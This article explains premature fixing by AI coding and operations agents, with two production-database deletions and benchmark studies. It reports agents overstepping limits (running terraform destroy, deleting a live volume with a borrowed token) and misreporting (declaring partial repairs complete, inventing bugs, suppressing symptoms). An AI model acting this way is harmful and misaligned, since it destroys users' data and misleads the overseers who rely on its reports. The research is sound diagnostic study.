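# Premature fixing by coding and operations agents, and training them to diagnose first

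## What is premature fixing?

Premature fixing is a failure in which an AI agent changes code or a running computer system before it has evidence that identifies the fault. An agent here is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives) connected to tools, so that its output can open a file or restart a server. A premature change can still work, because the definition depends only on the evidence the agent had when it made the change.

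### How the agents work

A coding agent starts with a copy of a program's code and a task in ordinary words, such as a user's complaint that an export button produces an empty file. The model writes a command, perhaps to search the code for the word "export". Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. In a typical session, the model reads files, edits them, and then runs the program or its tests (small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should), repeating these steps until it submits its changes. The loop doesn't enforce this order, so a model can edit a file at its second step, after reading a single error message.

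Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, choose which actions need their permission, and some let it act with few interruptions to save time (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, Fortune).

An operations agent investigates and changes systems that are already serving users. Engineers also call it an SRE agent, after site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, describes operations work as taking control actions to keep a system healthy, and regards an AI agent on call as a form of control automation. An operations agent's tools are much the same as a human engineer's. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) is a test environment that deliberately breaks cloud applications and has agents diagnose and repair them. The agents can query metrics, which are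 measurements over time such as requests per second, and search logs, the lines of text that programs write as they run. They can follow traces, which record a request's path through the system and the time it spent in each part. They can also use one command-line tool to list the programs running across the cluster of machines and to restart or reconfigure them. Each agent submits a written diagnosis and separately signals when it has finished trying to restore service.

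A coding agent's edits usually wait for a review or a release before they reach anyone. An operations agent can change a running system immediately unless its owners withhold that power, as one team at Amazon does. Somarouthu's *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (2026) describes an incident in which that team's agent posted a diagnosis on the ticket less than fourteen minutes after the alarm. The agent had ruled out competing explanations and recommended an action, but the decision was left to the on-call engineer. By the team's own count, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are read-only.

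Developers train many such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, an automatic check scores each attempt, often by whether the program's tests pass, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. A test-based check evaluates the final code, not the investigation before it.

### A checkout that times out

In this invented example, an online shop's checkout service queries a database for the customer's earlier orders and waits at most two seconds. One morning the query starts to take three seconds. Checkouts fail, and the high error rate triggers an alert. An agent reads the log, finds repeated timeouts after two seconds, and raises the limit to ten. Checkouts go through again, the alert clears, and the agent reports that it has resolved the problem.

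The cause was a missing index, a sorted lookup structure that lets a database find one customer's orders without reading the whole table. A release the night before had rebuilt the orders table without the index, so every checkout makes the database read the whole table, even after the agent's change. Customers now wait three seconds instead of a fraction of a second, and the delay will approach the new limit as the table grows.

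The missing index is the fault, the defect that caused the trouble. The failed checkouts and the alert are symptoms, the effects of the fault that users notice or monitors detect. Clark and colleagues use more precise terms, common in research on dependable computing. In their terms, a fault causes errors inside the system, such as the shop's slow query, and an error that becomes visible to users is a failure, as when a checkout fails.

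A diagnosis states which component is at fault and how, and gives evidence. For example, "The orders table has no index on the customer column, and the query plan shows the database reading every row" is a diagnosis, while "The database is slow" is too vague to be one. Mitigation is any action that restores service, as raising the limit did, whether or not it removes the fault. Repair removes the fault, here by putting the index back.

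Reproduction means making the reported failure happen again under controlled conditions. In the shop's case, the agent could run the same query on a copy of the database and time it. The copy would need to be about as large as the original, because on a practice database with two hundred orders the query finishes at once with or without the index. An agent that used only the small database would find nothing wrong, and tests run on it would pass both before and after the repair.

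The log line was evidence that something took too long, but several different faults would have produced the same line. Before changing the limit, the agent needed a discriminating test to choose among them. A discriminating test is an observation whose result depends on which candidate cause is true.

| Candidate cause | What the agent would observe if it were true |
|---|---|
| Missing index | The query is slow even when it runs alone, and the database reports reading the whole table |
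| Another job has locked the table | The database lists the query as waiting for a lock, and the query is fast once the job ends |
| Too few database connections | The trace shows the delay before the query starts, and the query itself is fast |
| Slow network | The database records a short running time while the checkout service records a long one |
| Limit set too low | The query has always taken about three seconds, and someone recently lowered the limit |

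Each of these observations takes a command or two and changes nothing. Raising the limit is a repair only in the last row. But the agent's change would have cleared the alert in every row, as long as the delay stayed under ten seconds, so the agent could not tell from the cleared alert which row applied. The agent in the example stopped searching for the cause. An engineer might also have raised the limit, but knowingly, to keep the shop selling while the search went on, and in some incidents that is the right order of work.

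### Four errors that look alike

From outside, several different mistakes look like "the agent changed the wrong thing". They have different remedies, so it is worth keeping them apart.

An agent can fix prematurely by editing code that has no defect. Suppose a customer of the same shop complains of a double charge, but the second entry is a temporary bank hold that will disappear in a few days. The right response is abstention, which means making no change. An agent that takes every complaint as proof of a defect will rewrite working payment code. Researchers can measure this tendency directly by giving an agent code that is already correct.

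An agent can repair the wrong fault only when something really is broken, and often more than one thing is. Clark and colleagues built such a problem with two simultaneous misconfigurations in a social-network application. One keeps a monitoring component from starting, which no user would notice. The other gives a service the wrong network port and makes user requests fail. An agent that fixes only the monitoring component has removed a real defect, but user requests still fail. The agents in their experiments tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the failure they were looking for, even when it was harmless background noise.

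Suppressing a symptom, as happened at the checkout, means acting on the visible trouble and leaving its cause in place. The classic method is to restart programs. Clark and colleagues report that in ITBench, an older collection of operations problems, a loop that only restarts programs can "solve" 8 of the 18 mitigation tasks by clearing the alert without fixing the defect.

An agent can also declare success too early after a correct diagnosis. It may find a missing index, write the command that restores it, and close the ticket without noticing that the command failed halfway. Or it may judge the fix by the error rate at four in the morning, when hardly anyone is shopping. This mistake is especially easy to make with what engineers call a metastable failure, in which a brief overload causes programs to repeat their requests, and the repeated requests keep the system overloaded after the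 original trigger has gone. A short lull in errors is weak evidence that such a system has recovered, and Clark and colleagues note that a benchmark's check has to keep monitoring it to tell recovery from relapse.

Premature fixing overlaps with all of these but differs from each because it depends on what the agent knew when it acted. An agent that restores the index on a hunch has fixed prematurely, even though the shop works again. An agent that investigates carefully but reaches a wrong diagnosis, on evidence that would have convinced most engineers, has not fixed prematurely, even though it repairs the wrong fault. Reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the check behind its reward without doing the work the check stands for, can produce the same edit, but it doesn't stem from a mistake about the fault.

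### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026 a coding agent destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), describes the evening in detail and includes some of the agent's output from just before the deletion.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud. The move used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a state file. He had put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform to save perhaps five or ten dollars a month, although the agent had advised against it. He had also just changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without a record of the existing infrastructure, Terraform began to build everything again. Grigorev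 saw the long list of new resources, stopped the run and asked the agent why this was happening, and it explained the cause correctly.

Grigorev then told the agent to separate the new duplicate resources from those of the live platform and delete only the duplicates. The agent reported that it had identified them with Amazon's command-line tool and was deleting them. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and, without his noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one. It then ran into a problem with the deletions and wrote, "I cannot do it. I will do a terraform destroy," adding that Terraform had created the resources and that removing them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler.

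The destroy command deletes everything the state file lists, and the file now in place listed the course platform. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of homework and project submissions, along with the network, the load balancers and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it a day later.

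The agent had already found out why the duplicates existed and, by its own report, which resources they were. But the message that announced the change of method, as Grigorev quotes it, does not explain why the first method had failed. The agent's argument was also valid only if the state file listed the duplicates and nothing else. Printing the file's contents with one command would have shown that it did not, and Grigorev's account mentions no such check. The agent diagnosed the first problem soundly, then fixed prematurely at the second obstacle. Grigorev had read the message, found it logical and let the command run, and he calls the incident his own fault. He has since stopped letting agents execute Terraform commands.

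A more famous deletion, which the AI Incident Database dates to 24 April 2026, is less clear on this point. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, was using Cursor's coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as its model. The founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent encountered a credential mismatch in the staging environment, a test copy of the system. It then took an access token from an unrelated file and deleted a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The volume held the live database, which Railway later recovered.

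When asked afterwards for its reasons, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. Those omissions concern what the deletion would destroy. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated. Neither that account nor Crane's establishes whether the agent had looked for the cause of the mismatch. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence because, as ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* points out, a model can produce a fluent explanation after the event that has no causal connection with what happened.

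## How often do coding agents edit code they have not diagnosed?

Accounts of single incidents can't show how often agents fix prematurely, because people write up the disasters and not the uneventful sessions. Counting premature fixes is also hard, because a researcher would have to judge what evidence the agent had at each edit. Researchers can avoid that judgment by giving the agent correct code and telling it there is a fault. Since the fault doesn't exist, any edit meant to fix it can't be based on a correct diagnosis.

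*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on bugs that have already been fixed. Its benchmark, FixedBench, uses 200 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 repair tasks. Each task contains a real bug report from an open-source Python project, the code before the repair, the developers' patch (the changed lines that fixed the bug), and tests that fail without the patch and pass with it. The researchers applied the patch, then gave agents the old report as if it were still open. Agents will meet such reports in ordinary work. Duplicates made up as much as 49% of bug reports in a 2013 study by Cavalcanti and colleagues.

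The code can start in any of three states. In the "novel" state, the bug is still there, as in the ordinary benchmark. In the "resolved" state, the developers' patch is already in place, so the agent should abstain from editing. In the "partial" state, the code contains a failed repair by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the agent still has work to do.

The paper counts an agent as abstaining if its submitted patch changes nothing except tests, comments, documentation and files that aren't code. An agent is not penalized for adding a test or a note that the issue is resolved. Any other changed line counts as a failure, even if it does no harm.

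The main experiment tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B, each in its maker's harness (the software that runs the model's commands and returns the results). Depending on the model, the agents made unneeded edits in 35 to 65% of the tasks. Conditions were favourable because the tests ran without any setup and the latest entry in the project's git history, its record of past changes, was the fix itself. When the researchers removed the history and left the agents to install the software themselves, the share of tasks in which the agent correctly made no edits fell from 65.0% to 50.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 60.5% to 52.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. Adding a ready-made test for the old bug raised this share only to 72.7% and 70.0%. These rates are for models from early 2026, and later ones may do better or worse.

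### Permission to do nothing

Gloaguen and colleagues gave two of the models the same tasks with four different prompts. Each percentage is the share of already fixed tasks in which the model correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | What it adds to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Nothing | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit | A request to edit the codebase to address the task | 56.5% | 36.5% |
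| Reproduce | An instruction to reproduce the issue, then fix it and check the result | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Abstain or fix | The same, but with an instruction to report the fact and change nothing if the issue is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

Only the prompt differed between these runs, so the comparison supports a causal claim. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly four to seven percentage points. Permission to abstain clearly helped both models, and the request to edit clearly hurt GPT-5.4 mini. The instruction to reproduce the issue made no difference to Sonnet and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The same prompt then includes an order to fix the issue, which an agent that finds nothing wrong cannot follow.

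Permission to abstain didn't make the agents visibly worse at fixing bugs that were really present. Success rates on these bugs stayed about the same under all four prompts, between 70.0 and 72.5% for Sonnet and between 60.8 and 69.0% for GPT-5.4 mini.

The paper attributes the unnecessary edits to an action bias, a tendency to act when doing nothing would be right, and suggests that this bias may come from training on tasks that nearly always require a change. The prompt experiment is consistent with that explanation but doesn't test it, because it didn't vary the training.

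More reasoning before each action didn't help much. As the researchers raised GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort through four settings, correct abstention went from 61.5% to 63.3%, 64.3% and 65.8%, which they report as no significant effect. Their test could hardly have detected one, because with only four settings, even a rise at every step gives a p-value of 0.083, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The size of the change, about four points compared with 28 for permission to abstain, is more informative. The main results also list 60.5% for this model at the highest setting, so two measurements at the same setting differ by more than the entire rise.

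### What the agents did before editing

The SRI Lab at ETH Zurich, which ran the experiment, has published several traces (step-by-step records of runs) from an earlier version of it. In one, GPT-5.4 mini works on task 11239 from Django, a Python web framework. The task concerns dbshell, a Django command that opens the database's own command-line program. The agent goes straight to the code that starts the PostgreSQL client and edits it, without first checking whether the problem still occurs or looking at the git history, where the latest change is the fix. It runs the relevant test only after the edit, then submits the change. A pass at that stage could not support the edit, because the code was already correct without it. When the prompt permits abstaining, the same model first tries to reproduce the issue and leaves the code unchanged.

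That earlier experiment used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from newer, less familiar projects. GPT-5.4 mini abstained correctly in 24% of them by default, in 30% when told to reproduce, and in 77% when given permission to abstain. These rates differ from those in the paper, but permission to abstain again raised the rate far more than the instruction to reproduce did.

Gloaguen and colleagues read 50 of Sonnet 4.6's traces, defined ten kinds of behaviour, and had GPT-5.4 look for them in the full set. The agent had tried to reproduce the issue before editing the code in 49.2% of the runs that correctly ended without an edit, compared with 30.0% of the runs that ended with an unneeded edit. It had checked the git history in 63.8% and 31.4% respectively. These associations don't establish that the checks prevented unneeded edits, because some bugs are easier to reproduce than others,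 and on those tasks it is also easier to notice that the bug has gone. GPT-5.4 also missed a quarter of the behaviours that human readers had marked.

The paper doesn't calculate a rate of premature fixing, but the same figures allow a rough estimate. Sonnet edited code in 35% of the tasks, and in 70% of those runs it had not first tried to reproduce the issue. That means it edited code without first trying to reproduce the issue in about a quarter of all runs. The estimate is rough because an agent can sometimes learn enough in other ways, such as by reading the code.

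In other runs the agent had evidence that the bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway. It explicitly acknowledged the fix in 25.7% of the runs that ended with an unneeded edit. When told to reproduce the issue, Sonnet recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs but abstained from editing in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% of runs it recognised the fix and still changed the code. With permission to abstain, it recognised the fix about as often (81.0%) but abstained in 80.5% of runs.

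In 87.1% of the runs with an unneeded edit, the agent had "fixed" a similar issue instead of the reported one. In 47.1%, it made an edit that left the program's behaviour the same, although human readers applied this second label less often than the labelling model did. In another trace from the ETH SRI Lab, GLM-5 discovers that an earlier change has already dealt with the reported issue. It then describes a nonexistent bug in an unrelated part of the code and submits a change for it without checking whether the change has any effect.

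### Code that is only partly fixed

Permission to abstain does harm when the code is still broken. Gloaguen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini on 150 tasks in the partial state, where the tests still failed after an earlier repair. With the bare bug report, Sonnet wrongly made no change in 70.7% of tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With permission to abstain, these rates rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. Permission also lowered the share of tasks resolved, from 8.7% to 6.0% for Sonnet and from 5.3% to 2.9% for GPT-5.4 mini. Without the failed patch, the models had resolved 27.3% and 24.4% of the same tasks.

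Given only the report, Sonnet left the code unchanged in 65.0% of the tasks where the code worked and 70.7% of those where it was broken. The two sets of tasks differ, so the small gap means little. But an agent that could tell working code from broken code would abstain far more often on working code, and neither model did. A high abstention rate on working code is therefore poor evidence that an agent has diagnosed anything.

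One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a failed patch may make the example in the bug report work but leave related cases broken. An agent that runs only that example sees no error and concludes that the issue is fixed.

### Answering a question with an edit

*RepoProbe* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models explain existing code. Its tasks involve no repair, unlike those in FixedBench, where the requested repair is unnecessary. The researchers collected 500 questions that developers had asked in the discussion forums of 50 GitHub projects. They ran 20 models in Claude Code and scored each answer against a checklist of facts from the reply that the developers had accepted. The best model, GPT-5.2, earned 62.7% of the points.

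Yang and colleagues sorted three leading models' low-scoring answers (those below 60%) into five kinds of failure. One kind, "edit bias", is offering new code or configuration instead of analysing what is already there. It accounted for 10.4% of GPT-5.2's low-scoring answers, 13.0% of a Claude model's and 24.0% of Gemini 3 Pro's. The share among all answers must be smaller. A more common failure was finding the relevant code but misreading it, which accounted for 32.7% of low-scoring answers on average. A language model assigned the labels, and the researchers checked by hand only the answers it had labelled as edit bias, so they could correct wrong uses of that label but could not find cases of edit bias that the model had labelled as something else.

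In one example, a user asks whether a project could add a setting for where it saves its logs, because the program crashes on Windows, where creating a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) needs special privileges. GPT-5.2 replies with a long plan for adding the setting. The setting would not fix the crash, because the program would still try to create the link in whichever folder the user chose. The project's maintainer instead proposes copying the file.

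The maintainer's answer is also an edit, so the example shows more about whether an answer addresses the fault than about whether it edits or explains. The user had also explicitly asked for a setting. RepoProbe reports how often such answers occur but does not vary the conditions, so its figures can't distinguish a model that hasn't understood the code from one that is taking the question literally.

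### The right file, but how much of it?

A coding agent has to find the relevant code before it can diagnose anything. *SWE-Explore* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this step without asking for a repair, using 848 tasks from 203 projects in ten programming languages. Agents received the issue and returned the five most relevant stretches of code, in order of importance. The researchers compared these with the lines that several successful repair runs had all read, plus a few others that a language model added because they mattered to the issue. They checked this reference set by hand.

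Five general coding agents, all running on GPT-5.4, found 64 to 68% of the reference files but covered only 14 to 19% of the reference lines. The reference lines are those that successful agents read, about 1,600 per task on average, and only a few of them may be faulty, so an agent could miss most of them and still find the fault. The low coverage also seems to be partly because the general agents returned only short excerpts from the relevant regions. CoSIL, a research system that searches by following the connections between pieces of code, touched about half of the reference regions, as the general agents did, but covered 79% of the lines.

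Zhang and colleagues also tested in a controlled experiment whether missing code matters. They showed a repair agent none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the reference regions, and nothing else in the project. On the easier of two sets of 150 tasks, the success rate stayed low up to half of the regions, then jumped between half and three quarters. Irrelevant code did little harm once the agent could see enough of the relevant code. On the harder set, seeing more code made much less difference. Because the researchers controlled what the agent saw, this is evidence that missing context causes failed repairs, at least on easier tasks and for an agent that can't look for more. Coding agents normally can, so the experiment doesn't measure how often they stop looking too soon.

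Other failures happen after the agent has found the right code. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 agent runs with the developers' patches. On SWE-bench Verified, it examined failures by the five more capable models in two common agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands. In 60 to 69% of these failures, the agent had edited at least half of the functions that the developers changed. On a second benchmark, which covers four programming languages, the share was 21 to 33% with SWE-agent, and the agents more often failed to open the right files or read the right functions.

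*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025), an older comparison of three agents, found that they located the right code less precisely than Kim and colleagues reported. Between 59 and 81% of failed patches changed the right files, but only 14 to 27% changed all the right functions. Among successful patches, 21 to 34% changed all the right functions. Kim and colleagues required only half of the functions, not all of them. But the developers' patches in their data change only about two functions on average, so the looser criterion probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

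An agent that edits the right function may still not know what is wrong with it. Kim and colleagues examined 914 failures in which the agent edited the right place but wrote the wrong patch. In 39.7% of them, the agent had undone its own progress, for instance by editing the right file three or more times and keeping none of the edits. In five runs, it wrote a patch identical to the developers' and later destroyed it, though all five patches passed the full tests when the researchers submitted them. An agent that replaces a correct patch with a wrong one presumably had no test that only the correct patch would pass.

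### Do agents that edit later succeed more often?

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), the largest study of the order in which agents take steps, analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Agents that made their first edit later tended to solve more tasks, with a rank correlation of +0.68 on a scale from −1 to +1. Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing tended to solve fewer, with a correlation of −0.78. At one extreme, an agent running on Claude 3 Opus edited immediately and solved 15.1% of the tasks. At the other, an agent on Claude Opus 4.5 made its first edit after about nine steps, and both agents that used this model solved more than 78%.

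But the correlations compare 19 agents that differ in much more than timing. Claude Opus 4.5 is a far stronger model than Claude 3 Opus, and it might solve more tasks even if it edited at once. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that each agent kept to its own habit on both simple and complex tasks. Strong models could therefore tend to edit late even if editing late contributes little to their success.

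Comparing the lengths of successful and failed runs can easily mislead, because agents take more steps on hard tasks and fail them more often. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs were 12.6 to 82.5% longer than successful ones, which could mean that agents were repeating work without making progress. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern within each agent they studied. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. This comparison removes the effect of task difficulty, but it doesn't show that longer runs cause success, because stronger agents may be the ones taking more steps.

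*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025), a smaller study, examined sequences of four consecutive actions in 120 runs by three older agents. Failed runs more often contained repeated identical actions, or one attempted fix after another with no test in between. Each agent had only about ten successful runs, so the study describes typical failures more than it measures their frequency.

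Testing whether investigating first causes success requires changing the order of steps while keeping the model the same. The "reproduce" prompt in FixedBench comes close. On already fixed code, it raised the share of Sonnet's runs that tried to reproduce the issue before any edit from 42.5% to 70.0%, but the rate of correct abstention barely changed. On bugs that were really present, Sonnet's success rate was 71.5% with the instruction and 72.0% without it. GPT-5.4 mini's rose from 60.8% to 67.5%, a difference within the margin of error. If the order of steps were the main reason for the correlation across agents, the prompt should have produced a clearer gain, but one prompt tested on two models is too little evidence to be sure.

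Agents also fail some tasks even when they investigate at length. Mehtiyev and Assunção identified twelve tasks that none of the 19 agents solved, although each needs only a small change in one file. The best agent found the right file in all twelve and edited it in ten. They attribute ten of the twelve failures to poor judgement about where in the program to intervene, with agents usually patching the symptom. One of these bugs, in the charting library matplotlib, doubles a figure's resolution each time a user saves and reloads it on some high-resolution screens. The best agent took 61 steps, correctly worked out that the resolution was doubling, and edited four files in the display code to prevent it. The developers fixed the bug by adding three lines to the code that saves the figure, which restore the original resolution before saving.

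## Do operations agents repair faults they have misidentified?

Benchmarks for coding agents record what an agent edited but seldom require it to state what it thought was wrong. SREGym requires a diagnosis before the agent finishes its work on the system, and it grades the diagnosis and the result separately. This makes it possible to count the runs in which an agent restored a service after naming the wrong fault.

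### How SREGym grades a diagnosis

Clark and colleagues built 90 problems, each of which runs an application, such as a web shop or a hotel booking service, under simulated customer traffic. The applications are managed by Kubernetes, widely used software that starts programs across a cluster of machines and restarts them when they crash. The faults range from wrong settings and buggy code to failing disks. Two older benchmarks supplied 34 of the problems, and another 43 closely resemble those. The other 13 involve failures that the older benchmarks lack, including hardware faults and metastable failures.

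A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the diagnosis with a description of the real fault and answers nine yes-or-no questions. Three are about location, such as whether the diagnosis names the component where the fault started or one that was only affected by it. Three are about the mechanism, including details such as the wrong port number. Three are about scope, meaning whether the diagnosis includes too many components or too few. A diagnosis needs at least seven favourable answers to pass, so it can't pass if it fails all three questions on one subject.

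A human expert independently graded 100 diagnoses and agreed with the grading model, Sonnet 4.6, on 95. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.90, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two other models agreed with the expert on 85 and 88. Sonnet 4.6 also powers two of the four agents in the experiment, which could bias its grading, but its close agreement with the expert makes this less of a worry.

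The agent doesn't learn whether its diagnosis was right. The second check, for mitigation, comes at the end of the run and requires both that the fault is gone and that the service is healthy.

### Success rates and the effect of noise

Clark and colleagues tested Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and Stratus, a research agent designed for operations work. They ran Stratus with two different models. Each agent attempted every problem three times without noise, for a total of 270 runs, and three more times with noise. Noise means brief disturbances that clear up by themselves, such as a program that crashes and restarts. The framework injected two at random every five minutes.

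| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis (quiet / noisy) | Successful mitigation (quiet / noisy) | Both (quiet / noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

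Noise lowered diagnostic accuracy by about ten percentage points for three of the agents and by about two for the weakest agent. It hardly affected mitigation, except for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, which often ran out of time on the noisy system.

Agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes noise and sometimes an ordinary feature of the application, such as a low memory limit. In one problem, the web shop's frontend lacked a setting it needed to send requests. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any run. Claude Code blamed the system that records request traces. Stratus blamed another program's low memory limit and raised it, which had no effect on the failure.

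In another problem, a setting makes programs pause too often to clear unused memory. In one run, the agent saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services, although the second service did its work in microseconds. The agent never looked at the memory setting and instead concluded that a network rule was delaying the traffic. It proposed fixes for that rule, which did not exist.

In a third problem, a database has the wrong password and the program that depends on it keeps crashing. Agents often blamed a shortage of memory, even though they had seen the database accept a network connection and then fail at the next step, which points to the login. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password but still settled on memory as the cause.

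### Successes after a wrong diagnosis

On the quiet system, Claude Code submitted a correct diagnosis in 196 of its 270 runs (72.6%) and succeeded in 164 of those (83.6%). It submitted a wrong diagnosis in the other 74 runs and succeeded in 40 of them (54.1%). About a fifth of its 204 successes therefore followed a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues publish only the percentages, from which the counts here and the last column of the table below are calculated.

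| Agent and model | Success after a correct diagnosis (quiet) | Success after a wrong diagnosis (quiet) | Share of successes that followed a wrong diagnosis (quiet / noisy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 83.6% | 54.1% | 20% / 30% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76.2% | 34.6% | 16% / 26% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 89.2% | 61.5% | 30% / 35% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 67.9% | 21.7% | 32% / 36% |

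Every agent's success rate was higher after a correct diagnosis, by 25 to 46 points across the quiet and noisy runs. Clark and colleagues take this as a sign that diagnosis helps guide the agent. That is plausible, but the same gap could appear even if diagnosis had no effect, because faults that are hard to identify are often also hard to fix.

Comparing runs on similar problems removes some of this effect. Without noise, calculating from the paper's figures, Claude Code succeeded on the problems from older benchmarks in 82% of the runs it had diagnosed correctly and 42% of the others. On the problems that resemble them, the rates were 87% and 46%. On the 13 new problems there was almost no difference: it succeeded in 11 of 15 runs after a correct diagnosis and 18 of 24 after a wrong one. With noise, it succeeded on these problems in 19 of 20 and 11 of 19, so there are too few runs to say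 much about them. Problems within each group also differ in difficulty. A proper test would give agents correct diagnoses on some runs and wrong ones on others, using the same problems, and SREGym doesn't do this.

Agents can also correct themselves after submitting a diagnosis. On the quiet system, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.88 mitigation attempts when its diagnosis was right and 3.82 when it was wrong. It ran 17 read-only commands during mitigation in the first case and 66 in the second. Stratus is designed to undo failed attempts and try again. Clark and colleagues saw some agents form new hypotheses when the failure persisted, and others match a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy and succeed without understanding the cause. They don't report how common each was.

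Some of the diagnoses counted as wrong were only incomplete. In the metastable problems, agents usually found the misconfigured application but missed the limit on computing resources that kept the system overloaded. They sometimes restored service anyway by correcting the configuration and restarting the affected programs. For these reasons, Claude Code probably still had the wrong fault in mind when it made the successful change in no more than a fifth of its quiet-system successes.

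On average, the agents ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change to the system, so simple haste doesn't explain the errors well. Two commands, one that shows the state of components and one that prints logs, made up about 87% of this reading. The number of commands doesn't show whether any of them tested one possible cause against another, and SREGym's requirement for a diagnosis may encourage agents to read first. Still, repairing the wrong part of a system after twenty inspections is a different problem from editing after a single error message.

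### Half a repair, declared complete

SREGym's agents used models from early 2026. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 3,000 runs on 20 tasks. Thirteen tasks involve a broken workplace chat application modelled on Slack, and the rest involve a broken business management system or online shop. Each agent had an hour. Success rates, averaged over the available reasoning-effort settings, ranged from 26% for Muse Spark 1.3 to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

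Incident-Arena grades repairs rather than diagnoses, because the researchers found automatic matching of the agents' wording too brittle. Each run has to pass two gates. The outcome gate keeps traffic flowing for three minutes after the agent finishes and measures errors, delays and the share of requests that succeed. The safety gate restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again to check whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. For every task, the researchers confirmed that a scripted repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

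Fu and colleagues also compared the agents' actions with the reference solution for each task. Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. That can be enough time for a real investigation, since three of the four agents in SREGym needed only about two to five minutes on average to submit a diagnosis on the quiet system.

The more serious problem came later, when agents left repairs incomplete on the twelve tasks with more than one fault. Agents made every change in the reference solution in 964 of the 1,779 runs on these tasks, and 53% of those runs passed. They made none of the changes in 220 runs, all of which failed. In the remaining 595 runs, they made some of the changes but not all. Only 15 of these runs passed, but the agents declared 549 of them complete.

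An agent can make a partial repair without having misidentified a fault. It may have identified one fault correctly and then stopped looking, or found both and failed to remove one. The record of actions isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but it shows that in the great majority of partial repairs the agent either didn't check whether the whole service had recovered or drew the wrong conclusion from its check.

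An agent can wrongly report a repair because its check was too brief. In a small additional experiment, Fu and colleagues altered one task so that a hidden process reintroduced a database fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault after testing the database with a single write, which happened to succeed before the fault returned. A second write a few seconds later would probably have exposed the problem. In the other six runs, the agent correctly reported a failure. On the unaltered task, the same agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

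### Stopping too early and carrying on too long

Across all 20 tasks, agents made every change in the reference solution in 1,638 of the 2,967 runs with a usable record, but 672 of those 1,638 runs still failed.

Of those 672 runs, 340 failed only the outcome gate because the agent had removed the fault but the service had not recovered. In some, the repair needed more time, for example because a backlog of messages was still draining when the agent declared success. More often, the fault had left damage behind, such as duplicate records, and the service could not return to normal until someone cleaned it up. Most of these services stayed outside their normal range for the whole grading period.

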